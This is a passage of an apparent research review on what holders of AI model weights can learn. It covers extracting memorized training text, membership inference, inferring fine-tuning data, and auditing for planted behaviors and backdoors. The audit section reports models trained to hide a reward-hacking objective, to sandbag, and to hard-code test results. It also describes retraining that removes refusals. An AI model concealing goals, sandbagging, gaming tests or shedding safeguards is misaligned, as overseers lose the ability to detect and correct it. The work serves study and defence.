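Looser matching alone does not explain the near-verbatim figures, because the rates on 5,000 articles published after the training cutoff stayed close to zero. The figures may be too low, since the method finds only some of the possible near-copies. Llama 2 70B had 1,606 windows in *The Great Gatsby* that passed only when the researchers allowed small edits, and for about 80 percent of those the exact text had a probability of zero. A typical difference was a space after a dash. A reader would hardly notice this in a novel, but a changed character would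 make a password or a set of coordinates useless.

The length standard is central to a dispute over the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that large commercial chatbots reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of certain copyrighted books after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted any run of five matching words. It also pooled matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contained. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could build a matching phrase from words in the prompt. The experiments did not apply the same procedure to books the models had never seen. They did include one comparison in which the further training used invented stories, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

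Cooper accepts that the longest matches in that paper, which run to about 460 words, are genuine. Cooper helped develop the rival measures of coverage and so has a stake in the argument, but the missing comparison is still a real gap. The paper did not report how long the pooled matches were, so it is unknown how much of the 85 to 90 percent would remain after that comparison.

### Text that a chatbot withholds

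Most people use chat models, which developers have trained further to hold a conversation. These models seldom continue a passage from a book, so they can appear to have forgotten it. Ma and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books. The base version reproduced five well, while the chat version reproduced none.

They then trained the chat version a little further on other books. Its scores rose noticeably for the same five books, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* returned to about 90 percent similarity, close to the base version's level. The scores of the other four did not improve. Project Gutenberg had added two of those only after the model's training cutoff, and the other two were obscure, so the model may never have trained on any of them. The same extra training did little for the base version, which had no suppressed text to recover. The extra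 training used none of the nine books, so the recovered text must already have been in the weights. The extra training also changed only a tiny fraction of the weights.

Cooper, who criticized the 85 to 90 percent claim, agrees that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. In earlier work, Cooper and others recovered passages of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way, using OpenAI's paid service for customizing its models. Once someone else has the weights, a developer therefore can't rely on the model's tendency not to recite memorized text.

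Placing extra text before a prompt gives little protection against extraction. Products often put instructions or retrieved documents ahead of a user's question, and some earlier research suggested that this reduces leaks. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested 50,000 web passages on three open-weight chat models, with and without an extra document before each prefix (*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, 2026). The document lowered the total number of extractable passages, but mainly by removing ones that had barely met the threshold. Strongly memorized passages stayed extractable, especially with longer prefixes, and a few passages became extractable only when the document was present. Anyone who holds the weights can also leave out the extra text.

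Training a public model further on new data can leave much of its original training data extractable. Barmina and colleagues tested DFM Decoder, which was made by continuing Comma's training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third data of the kind Comma was originally trained on. When prompted with the beginnings of original training documents, DFM Decoder reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the original data in 11.4 percent of its outputs, compared with 13.6 percent for Comma. The additional training was only 1.5 percent as long as the original and included some of the old material, so training for longer or on only new data might reduce extraction more.

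### Confirming known text and discovering unknown text

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers who already had the text they were trying to extract. The window test requires at least half of a book for its prefixes, and the researchers need the other half to check the output. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that nobody would realistically copy a book this way. A suffix at the 0.1 percent threshold would turn up about once in a thousand attempts, with nothing to indicate which attempt was right.

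The *Harry Potter* result comes closer to discovery, since the model needed only a few words to begin. But the team chose that book because the window test, which used the complete text, had already shown that the model had memorized all of it. Someone without the text could have prompted the same model with the opening words of a book it had not memorized and received several hundred pages of fluent but invented text.

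The prefix test is a reasonable model of the position of some adversaries, who have only part of a document, such as the first page of a report. In the experiments of Barmina and colleagues, 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs gave the true next 50 tokens, depending on the model and the training data. Counting a document as a success if any of ten attempts worked raised the range only to 1.8–3.1 percent. The matches came mostly from documents with many copies, and a confidential report usually has few.

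An adversary with no text to use as a prompt can run the model without one. Models do produce training data this way, sometimes more often than when they are given the start of a real document. Barmina and colleagues generated 10,000 outputs from each model without a prompt and searched the full training data for each one. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

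| Model and training data | No prompt | Start of a training document as prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (web text and other sources) | 41.4% | 9.0% |
| Comma (openly licensed English text) | 17.7% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder (the Danish text only) | 11.0% | 10.1% |

Most of the recovered text was boilerplate. Of the 100 matching OLMo 3 outputs the team inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. About half of Comma's long matches were licenses and code. The Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auctions and rentals. The models also produced rarer text. Of Comma's unprompted outputs, 6.6 percent contained a long passage whose opening occurs only once in its training data, compared with 0.4 percent for OLMo 3.

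Recent training can also dominate a model's unprompted output. DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish, and 11 percent of its outputs contained a long match with the Danish collection, compared with 1.9 percent for the much larger English one. If an organization trains a public model further on its own documents, the model's output might tilt towards them in a similar way, although the Danish collection held billions of tokens and most private collections are far smaller.

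These experiments could separate memorized text from invented text only because the researchers had the complete training data, which for OLMo 3 required a 52-terabyte index to search. Someone with a captured model has its outputs but not the training data to check them against. They can look for public text, such as a novel or a software license, on the internet, but they could have found it there without the model, and they have no such reference for secret text.

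Full access to the weights is of limited help in telling memorized text from invented text. The holder can calculate how probable the model considers any sentence it has produced, but a model's own output tends to be probable under that model whether it is memorized or made up, so a high probability is weak evidence of memorization. The test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that researchers select the passage they are judging in the same way as the unseen passages. Text that the model generated doesn't meet that condition, and the holder has no collection of outputs known to be invented to compare it with.

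Models also often make things up, as Gemma 3 1B did in its science articles, which contained many incorrect claims. If a captured model named an army unit and its base, the holder would be unsure whether the pairing came from a training document or was just a plausible combination of words. The output could still be a useful lead if the holder could check it against satellite images, intercepted messages or prisoners' accounts.

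### Personal data and secrets

Personal data is harder to study by these methods because a phone number or password takes up far fewer than 50 tokens, the usual minimum for a claim of extraction. That minimum exists because ordinary prose is predictable, as the 10-token Wikipedia test showed, but random numbers aren't. A model that had never seen a particular ten-digit number would have about one chance in ten billion of guessing it, so a researcher who knows the number and sees the model supply it for the right person has strong evidence of extraction from very few tokens. Comparing the model's probability for the real number with its probabilities for other numbers in the same format would make this evidence comparable to that from the book tests.

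That works only for someone who already has the number. An adversary who doesn't can't tell a memorized phone number from an invented one by reading the output. They can check some details outside the model, for example by calling the number or testing whether an email address exists, but they can't check a statement that two people met on a certain date in these ways.

Repetition probably matters as much for personal data as for books. A phone number in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends, so a training set may contain many copies of it. A medical result or an agent's name may occur only once, and for passages that occurred once, the success rates were 0.9 percent in Comma and 0.2 percent in OLMo 3. Those rates are averages over ordinary documents, so they don't rule out that a model memorized a particular unusual item. Even at such rates, a developer with thousands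 of confidential records in its training data would expect some of them to be extractable, without knowing which.

In the near-verbatim study, Cooper and colleagues also tested the Pythia models on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the staff of a failed energy company. As the models grew, the share of extraction probability from exact text, rather than versions with small changes, rose sharply. This suggests that larger models are a greater concern for private details such as phone numbers, where one wrong digit gives someone else's number.

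## Inference experiments: what weights reveal about data they do not reproduce

Training on a document changes a model's weights even if the model cannot reproduce the document. Researchers have used such changes to judge whether a particular record was in the training data, to estimate the mix of data sources, and to identify the subject of specialized training. A few have also tried to reconstruct training images.

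### Whether one record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a record the adversary already has, such as a photograph or a patient's scan, was in the model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the examples it uses, so a low loss on the record suggests that the developer trained on it. But an easy record can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. In stronger attacks, the adversary therefore trains similar models, called reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's losses on the record are closer to the target model's.

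Researchers score an attack by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of training records it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of other records it flags by mistake. Loosening the threshold for flagging a record raises both. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

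How far to trust a flag also depends on p, the share of candidate records that really were in the training data:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, applied this formula to published attacks. One attack on an image classifier flagged 7.3 percent of the training images and 0.1 percent of the others. By the formula, about 99 percent of the flagged images are training images if half the candidates are, 89 percent if one in ten is, and about 7 percent if one in a thousand is. An adversary searching a large photo archive for the few pictures that reached a developer would be in the last situation.

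Earlier membership inference tests on language models used either weak attacks without reference models, which often did no better than guessing, or strong attacks on very small models. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared documents from before and after the model's training cutoff. Newer documents differ in topic and wording, so a test can tell the two groups apart without detecting whether a document was in the training data.

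Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by training more than 4,000 models themselves. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on up to 50 million web documents. The researchers trained each model on a random half of a pool of documents, so they knew exactly which documents were in its training data. They used 128 reference models for each attack.

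When each model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights and lowest, at 0.553, for the largest model. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million weights trained for one pass on a smaller set of about 1 million documents. Repetition also helped the attack. For a model of the same size trained on the rule-of-thumb amount of text, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. For a smaller model, it was 0.744 after two passes through half the data and 0.620 after one pass through all of it.

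Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be training data, only 713 were. Half of the candidates in that experiment were training documents. If only one in ten had been, about 22 percent of the attack's top-rated documents would have been training data. The researchers then tried to extract the 713 documents, and the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Membership inference can therefore work on documents that the model would practically never reproduce.

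Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 query-only attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether each attack was practical to run and reached 95 percent precision when one candidate in ten was a training record. They also checked whether the target model was accurate enough for real use and not badly overfitted, that is, not much better on its training data than on new data. No attack met all these conditions, and they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice.

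That conclusion applies better to a company's well-trained product than to a captured military model. An intelligence analyst can use a lead that is probably right, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that weaker inferences may provide leads. They count an attack as expensive if it needs several extra models, but a state with suitable data could easily train a hundred small detectors. A developer with only a few hundred pictures of a rare vehicle may also be unable to avoid overfitting. One classifier in the review labeled all its training photographs correctly but only 60 percent of new ones. LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues used, flagged 11.2 percent of that classifier's training photographs and only one in 100,000 of the photographs it was not trained on. At those rates, about 92 percent of the flags would be right even if only one candidate in a thousand was a training photograph.

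### Whether the weights add anything to the loss

These attacks need only the loss on a record, which an outsider can calculate if a service reports its model's probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether someone with the weights can do better.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that they cannot. They treated training as a random process and assumed that the probability of ending up with the weights θ is proportional to

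exp(−(1/T) × Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)).

The sum covers the training records zᵢ, ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on each one, and T measures how random the training is. Adding a record z₁ to the training data multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(θ, z₁)/T), apart from a constant that does not depend on the weights. When the adversary compares the case with z₁ and the case without it, everything else about the weights cancels out. What remains is

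score = (τ(z₁) − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T,

where τ(z₁) is the typical loss on z₁ among models that never trained on it. A positive score favors membership. The weights enter this score only through the loss, so gradients and activations add nothing.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the assumption that training takes smaller and smaller steps with specially designed noise, because real training takes steps of a substantial size and then stops. From a more realistic description, they derived a best possible score that also depends on the record's gradient and on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. Only someone with the weights can calculate these. The derivation assumes, among other things, that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. They expect this to hold except for outliers, which Feldman's theory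 implies are the records a model is most likely to memorize.

They tested an attack based on this score on small networks. The table gives its AUC beside those of two attacks that use only the loss.

| Training data | Loss alone | Loss with reference models (LiRA) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

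The attack did much better on the shopping records. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found 7.5 percent of the training records, compared with 1.0 percent for LiRA. But it assumes that the attacker already knows every other record in the training data, and its performance fell severely without that knowledge. Access to the weights helped somewhat. On a smaller set of shopping records, the attack reached an AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.737 for a loss-based attack with the same knowledge. Because the attack requires knowing the other records, Suri and colleagues offer it to auditors who have the data and do not claim that it is a better attack for an adversary.

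Other work is mixed on whether access to a model's weights improves membership inference. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports that attacks with full access typically obtain stronger signals. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), an attack that used only a language model's generated text matched or beat leading white-box attacks. Researchers have had little reason to pursue the question because, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes, outsiders rarely have white-box access to commercial language models.

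These studies establish no large advantage on a single record for a holder who lacks the training data. The holder can still compute the exact loss on any record, which many commercial services don't supply. If the developer fine-tuned the captured model from a public one, the holder can also compare the two sets of weights.

### The make-up of the training data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared base and fine-tuned weights to look for public text that could stand in for secret fine-tuning data. The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. For any public document, a researcher can calculate the direction in which training on it would move the base model. The team searched for a set of documents that together would move the base model in the same direction as the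 real fine-tuning.

In the main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 355 million weights to sort text into categories. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that were not in the fine-tuning data and labeled them with the fine-tuned model. They trained a new model on these labeled passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
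|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected text was a useful substitute for the original, especially for news, but did not closely resemble it. On the news task, the distance in meaning from the true data was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for selected ones, and 0.685 when the researchers swapped in real training examples.

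A second experiment, on Llama models fine-tuned on general documents, showed more clearly that selected text can be useful for training without being much closer to the real data than random text is. A new model with 3 billion weights trained on the selected text had a perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data. Yet the distance to the true data was almost the same for the selected text (1.329) as for random text (1.331). The authors think the pool already resembled the fine-tuning data, which left little room for improvement. Whatever the reason, an adversary could not rely on the selected documents to show what data the developer had used.

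The method works better if the candidate pool contains some of the real data. As the researchers raised the share of true fine-tuning examples in the pool, the selection moved closer to the original dataset. Developers who fine-tune on public documents and keep only their selection secret are therefore more exposed than developers whose documents are private.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to recover the proportions in which a developer had mixed several sources of fine-tuning data. Their method also uses the path from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights, measuring how strongly sample texts from each source move the model along it. A source that made up much of the data should have a stronger effect.

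They tested this on four public text collections, treating each category, such as sports news or five-star reviews, as a separate source. For each collection, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 5,000 examples of each mixture. They then compared each source's estimated share of the data with its true share. The best version of the method had a mean absolute error of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2.

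Guessing equal shares for every source gives an error of 0.154, so the GPT-2 result is a modest improvement. On the collection with ten sources, the GPT-2 error was 0.064, against 0.069 for equal shares, so the method barely improved on guessing there. A simpler approach uses membership inference on sample texts, checking how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each. Its error was 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2.

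The best results also required the researchers to fine-tune dozens of models on known mixtures, to learn how the measurements relate to the shares. Without this step, the error for BERT was 0.086, worse than with the membership approach. Both versions need the base model, a list of the possible sources and labeled samples from each. Huang and colleagues have not tested large models, which developers usually fine-tune in several stages with different goals. An adversary who wanted to know how much of a detector's training data came from night cameras would first have to suspect that some of it did, and would need similar pictures.

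### The subject of specialized training

Both methods require the holder to already have candidate texts or sources. Minder and colleagues (2025) needed neither in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 language models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow theme from one of seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, and others had learned to give dangerous medical advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

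Minder and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model and its base model the same ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. The two models' activations on the first few tokens differed consistently, and the difference carried information about the theme of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers translated the difference into words, a model trained on risky financial advice yielded "stocks," "options" and "investments," and one trained on false facts about baking cakes yielded "culinary." When they added the difference to a model's activations as it generated text, its answers to unrelated requests came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

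To measure how much this helped, the team gave the findings to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for. Other agents could only chat with the base and fine-tuned models. The agent with the findings did more than twice as well as the others at naming the broad purpose and over 30 times better at naming specific details. This is the largest gain from full access over query access among the experiments in this section. The agent recovered a description of the data, but the team did not recover the documents themselves.

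The traces seem to come from uniform data. If every fine-tuning example concerns cakes, training can lower the error by pushing the model toward cakes even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated documents into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, although in some cases the model learned the intended material less well. They also warn that models fine-tuned on such uniform data may not represent the effects of broader fine-tuning, such as turning a base model into a chatbot.

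A researcher can sometimes learn about training data without any base model. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, and described their training data only in general terms. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (Lennart Finke, 2025) compares the overall magnitudes of the lists of numbers that represent each of about 200,000 tokens in the weights. About 936 tokens had very small values, probably because they never occurred in training and a routine that shrinks unused weights had reduced them. Many were reserved markers and fragments of characters, so their absence is unsurprising.

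The tokens with the largest values were more informative. The English ones included words common in computer code and step-by-step reasoning. Those in other scripts included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke then asked the gpt-oss models and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models to translate 50 such tokens. A language model receives a token as a number and can't see its characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in training. The models translated some reliably and failed on others. They were more likely to translate phrases that occur more often on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of 0.448). Finke takes this as weak evidence that OpenAI collected text there.

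One reader objected that the size of a token's values depends on many things, and that the argument about unused tokens assumes training details OpenAI had not published. The translation test doesn't depend on those assumptions. Some of the evidence came from a companion file, the list of tokens, which contained the strange phrases. OpenAI's closed models use the same list, so someone who obtains one model may learn something about the data behind the others.

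### Rebuilding training images

A detector's weights might help an adversary recover a training photograph, though its output does not. An image is a grid of numbers that software can adjust gradually until it fits what the weights imply about the training data. Text consists of separate tokens that can't change gradually, so Morris, Yin and colleagues selected existing documents instead of generating new ones.

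In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues reconstructed recognizable training pictures from the weights of small image classifiers. They used a mathematical result about simple networks that sort inputs into two classes. If such a network is trained long enough, its weights approach a combination of contributions from individual training examples, mainly those closest to the boundary between the classes. The researchers searched for pictures whose contributions would combine to produce the weights, and some of the pictures they found closely matched real training images.

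The conditions were very favorable for reconstruction, because the networks had been trained on about 500 tiny images and had more weights than those images had pixel values. By contrast, a 10 MB detector with 16-bit weights has about 5 million weights, while just 300 frames of 640 by 640 pixels contain about 370 million pixel values. Later researchers extended the method to more than two classes and to other ways of training, still with small networks. Borja Balle and colleagues, also in 2022, reconstructed single images from classifiers, but assumed that the adversary had every other training image.

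In 2024, Christina Runkel and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the images from which the search starts. From random starting points, the search could produce pictures that looked like valid training images but had never been in the training data. An adversary couldn't tell which pictures came from the training data, much as someone reading a language model's output can't tell memorized text from invented text.

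### Small military and medical models

The experiments suggest that an adversary can learn more about the training data when that data was narrow and the adversary can compare the model with its base. Membership inference was weak on language models trained for a single pass over a large, varied set of web text, while an agent could often name the theme of a model fine-tuned on one subject. These studies measured different things on different models, so the comparison is rough. Experiments that changed one factor at a time provide better evidence. Hayes and colleagues raised the AUC by repeating the training data, and Minder and colleagues removed most of the trace left by fine-tuning by adding unrelated data. It is less certain how much having the base model helps, because most of the studies that used one built their methods around it.

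A small military detector could easily have both features. Its developer may start from a public model and train it for many passes over a few thousand pictures of a few kinds of vehicle, taken by one type of camera. The holder might then try to infer the camera, the viewing angle or the terrain. But the method that exposed the themes of language models' training data turns activations into words, and a detector that outputs labels and positions has no vocabulary for this. The holder would also have to identify the public model, and would lose much of the advantage if the developer had trained from scratch or mixed in ordinary pictures. The holder can learn the target types more easily from companion files, as Ukrainian experts did with a captured drone.

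Membership inference is of limited use against secret military pictures, because the adversary must already have a picture to test whether the model was trained on it. The method could show that a photograph had leaked from one side to the other, or that an army had trained on images from a particular public source.

The risk is more direct in medicine. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, proof that a person's record was in the data reveals that the person has HIV. Jebreel and colleagues argue that such proof is rarely conclusive, because several people may share the details that the attacker knows. This argument is strong when the attacker knows only a few facts, such as age and postcode, but weaker when the attacker has a complete scan, which is practically unique. Someone who has the scan may already know the diagnosis.

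Results on medical records depend heavily on the model. In one experiment that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed, LiRA flagged 33.2 percent of the training records in a set of Texas hospital data and only 0.1 percent of the others. If one candidate in ten is a training record, about 97 percent of those flags are right. Other researchers' models for the same data were heavily overfitted. One was correct on every training record but only 53 percent of new ones. On a small hepatitis dataset, another attack wrongly flagged no one but identified only one patient.

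None of the studies described here tested a fine-tuned object detector, a model trained on classified pictures, or a model taken from a device in use. Only the developer of a real military model could check what an outsider had inferred from it, and the developer would have little reason to publish the answer.

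## Audits and elicitation tests: capabilities and hidden behavior

Someone who holds a model's weights can find out what the model does much more easily than what data its developer trained it on. They can run it on inputs they choose and observe the results, without reconstructing any training examples. If they show a captured detector a hundred pictures of fuel trucks and it labels ninety correctly, they know roughly how well it recognizes fuel trucks. Behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances is harder to find, and so are abilities the developer has suppressed. Researchers have measured how often auditors find such behavior and how much more a model can do after someone retrains it, though nearly all of this work concerns language models.

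### What the weights leave out

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. A thief with the weights of a leading model can run it immediately, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research, but does not learn how to build the next one. A thief who learns a new training method has no working model, but can apply the method to every model they build afterwards if they have enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. One of the report's examples is the method of improving chatbots with people's ratings of their answers. An adversary who had learned this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

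The weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But they don't include the training code, the training data or the results of the developer's failed experiments, and they don't record how the developer chose the data or planned the training. This limits how long a theft stays valuable, because a thief who can't repeat the developer's work has only a model that falls behind as others improve. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

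Running a large model also takes hardware that few thieves own. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The weights take up 6 TB at two bytes each, or 1.5 TB if compressed to half a byte each, while a good home graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes of memory. The holder would need to own or rent a server with many specialized chips. A small model from a phone or drone doesn't have this problem, because its developer designed it for small hardware and the captured device may still work.

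A thief who copies only the weights does not get the software that the product connected to them, such as a chatbot's web search or the flight software that acts on a detector's output. Until the thief replaces that software, the stolen model may do less than the product did.

### Searching for planted behavior

Researchers use auditing games to study how to find hidden behavior. One group trains a model to behave in some undesirable way, and others try to discover what it is. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developer intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

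That count does not measure how much the weights contributed, because at least one technique that Marks and colleagues introduced requires no view of the model's internals. It only changes which side of a conversation the model writes. In a separate 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its real ability on tests. Auditors with only query access could not identify the sandbagging models. A poor score from a captured model is therefore weaker evidence than a good one, because the model may lack the ability or its developer may have trained it to appear weak.

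Auditing games with human participants are hard to repeat because the participants learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so that they could compare many tools on the same models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each model its behavior through either sample conversations that display it or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two kinds of further training to keep the model from revealing the behavior when asked.

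The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because an adversary who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which guess to believe.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

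One reason is that these tools also produced false leads. When the researchers altered activations to push a model toward honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent, because the altered models often described faults they didn't have. The agent also failed to use a good lead. A tool showed that one model's activations related to the format of programming contests, and that model hard-coded the expected test results so that its code appeared to solve impossible problems. The agent asked generic coding questions and missed this.

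The benefit of reading activations also varied by behavior. By chatting with a model that was skeptical of specific laws regulating AI, the agent discovered the skepticism in 1 of 16 runs. One tool that read activations raised the count to 8, and another raised it to 14. No such tool helped with the model that favored Anthropic's researchers, but with a tool that only sampled text from the model, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to train the behavior into the model.

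These results do not show that an ordinary customer can learn as much as a thief, because some of the successful tools need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. A company can withhold that control from customers but not from someone who has the weights. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may use the tools better. On the other hand, behavior that researchers plant through narrow training may be easier to find than behavior that emerges gradually. In Minder and colleagues' work on traces of fine-tuning, activations greatly helped an agent, but the models were trained on a single theme.

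### Detecting hidden triggers

A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a short phrase might make a helpful model respond with insults or write insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves almost normally the rest of the time, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

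Someone who captures a model has two reasons to look for a backdoor. The developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have planted one that would affect the new holder, and a trigger found in one copy should also work on other copies still in use. Finding a trigger by trial and error is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases.

Having the weights makes it much easier to search for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies partly on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples that created the backdoor, and partly on the model's internal computation, so it cannot scan a model that is available only through queries.

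The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88 percent. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the text it collected or ranked other phrases above the trigger. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. The scanner detected five of these, one of them through a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

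Recovering the exact trigger was often unnecessary, because many of the backdoors also responded to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in twenty would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 15 percent of that scanner's flags would be correct. Someone examining a single captured model would therefore want to check that the suspected trigger changes the model's behavior before trusting a flag, and the scanner's output allows this check.

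How well the method works also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 outputs generated without a prompt, only one related to the topic, and even that one would not have set off the backdoor. This tested only one step of the scanner, but the result agrees with the limits that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They focused on fixed triggers, and they expect that an adversary could train a model to ignore near-misses.

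Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. The experiments covered only language models, so they don't show how often the scanner would work on an image detector, whose trigger might be a painted shape.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

An audit of an unmodified model does not set an upper limit on what someone who has its weights can make it do, because they can retrain it, and safeguards trained into a model do not reliably survive retraining. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore have reason to measure the model's abilities after hostile retraining.

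Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it tested how capable an adversary could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model to score as high as possible, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

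Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model still scored lower than o3 on all but one, where it scored one point higher. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On average across four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

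On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version can therefore greatly understate a model's ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and connecting a web browser. An adversary who had only the weights would need to supply a similar tool.

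Retraining hardly changed the model's cybersecurity scores. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. No model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which a little more training on hacking did not fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts could be practical for someone using their own copy to search open-source code offline, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

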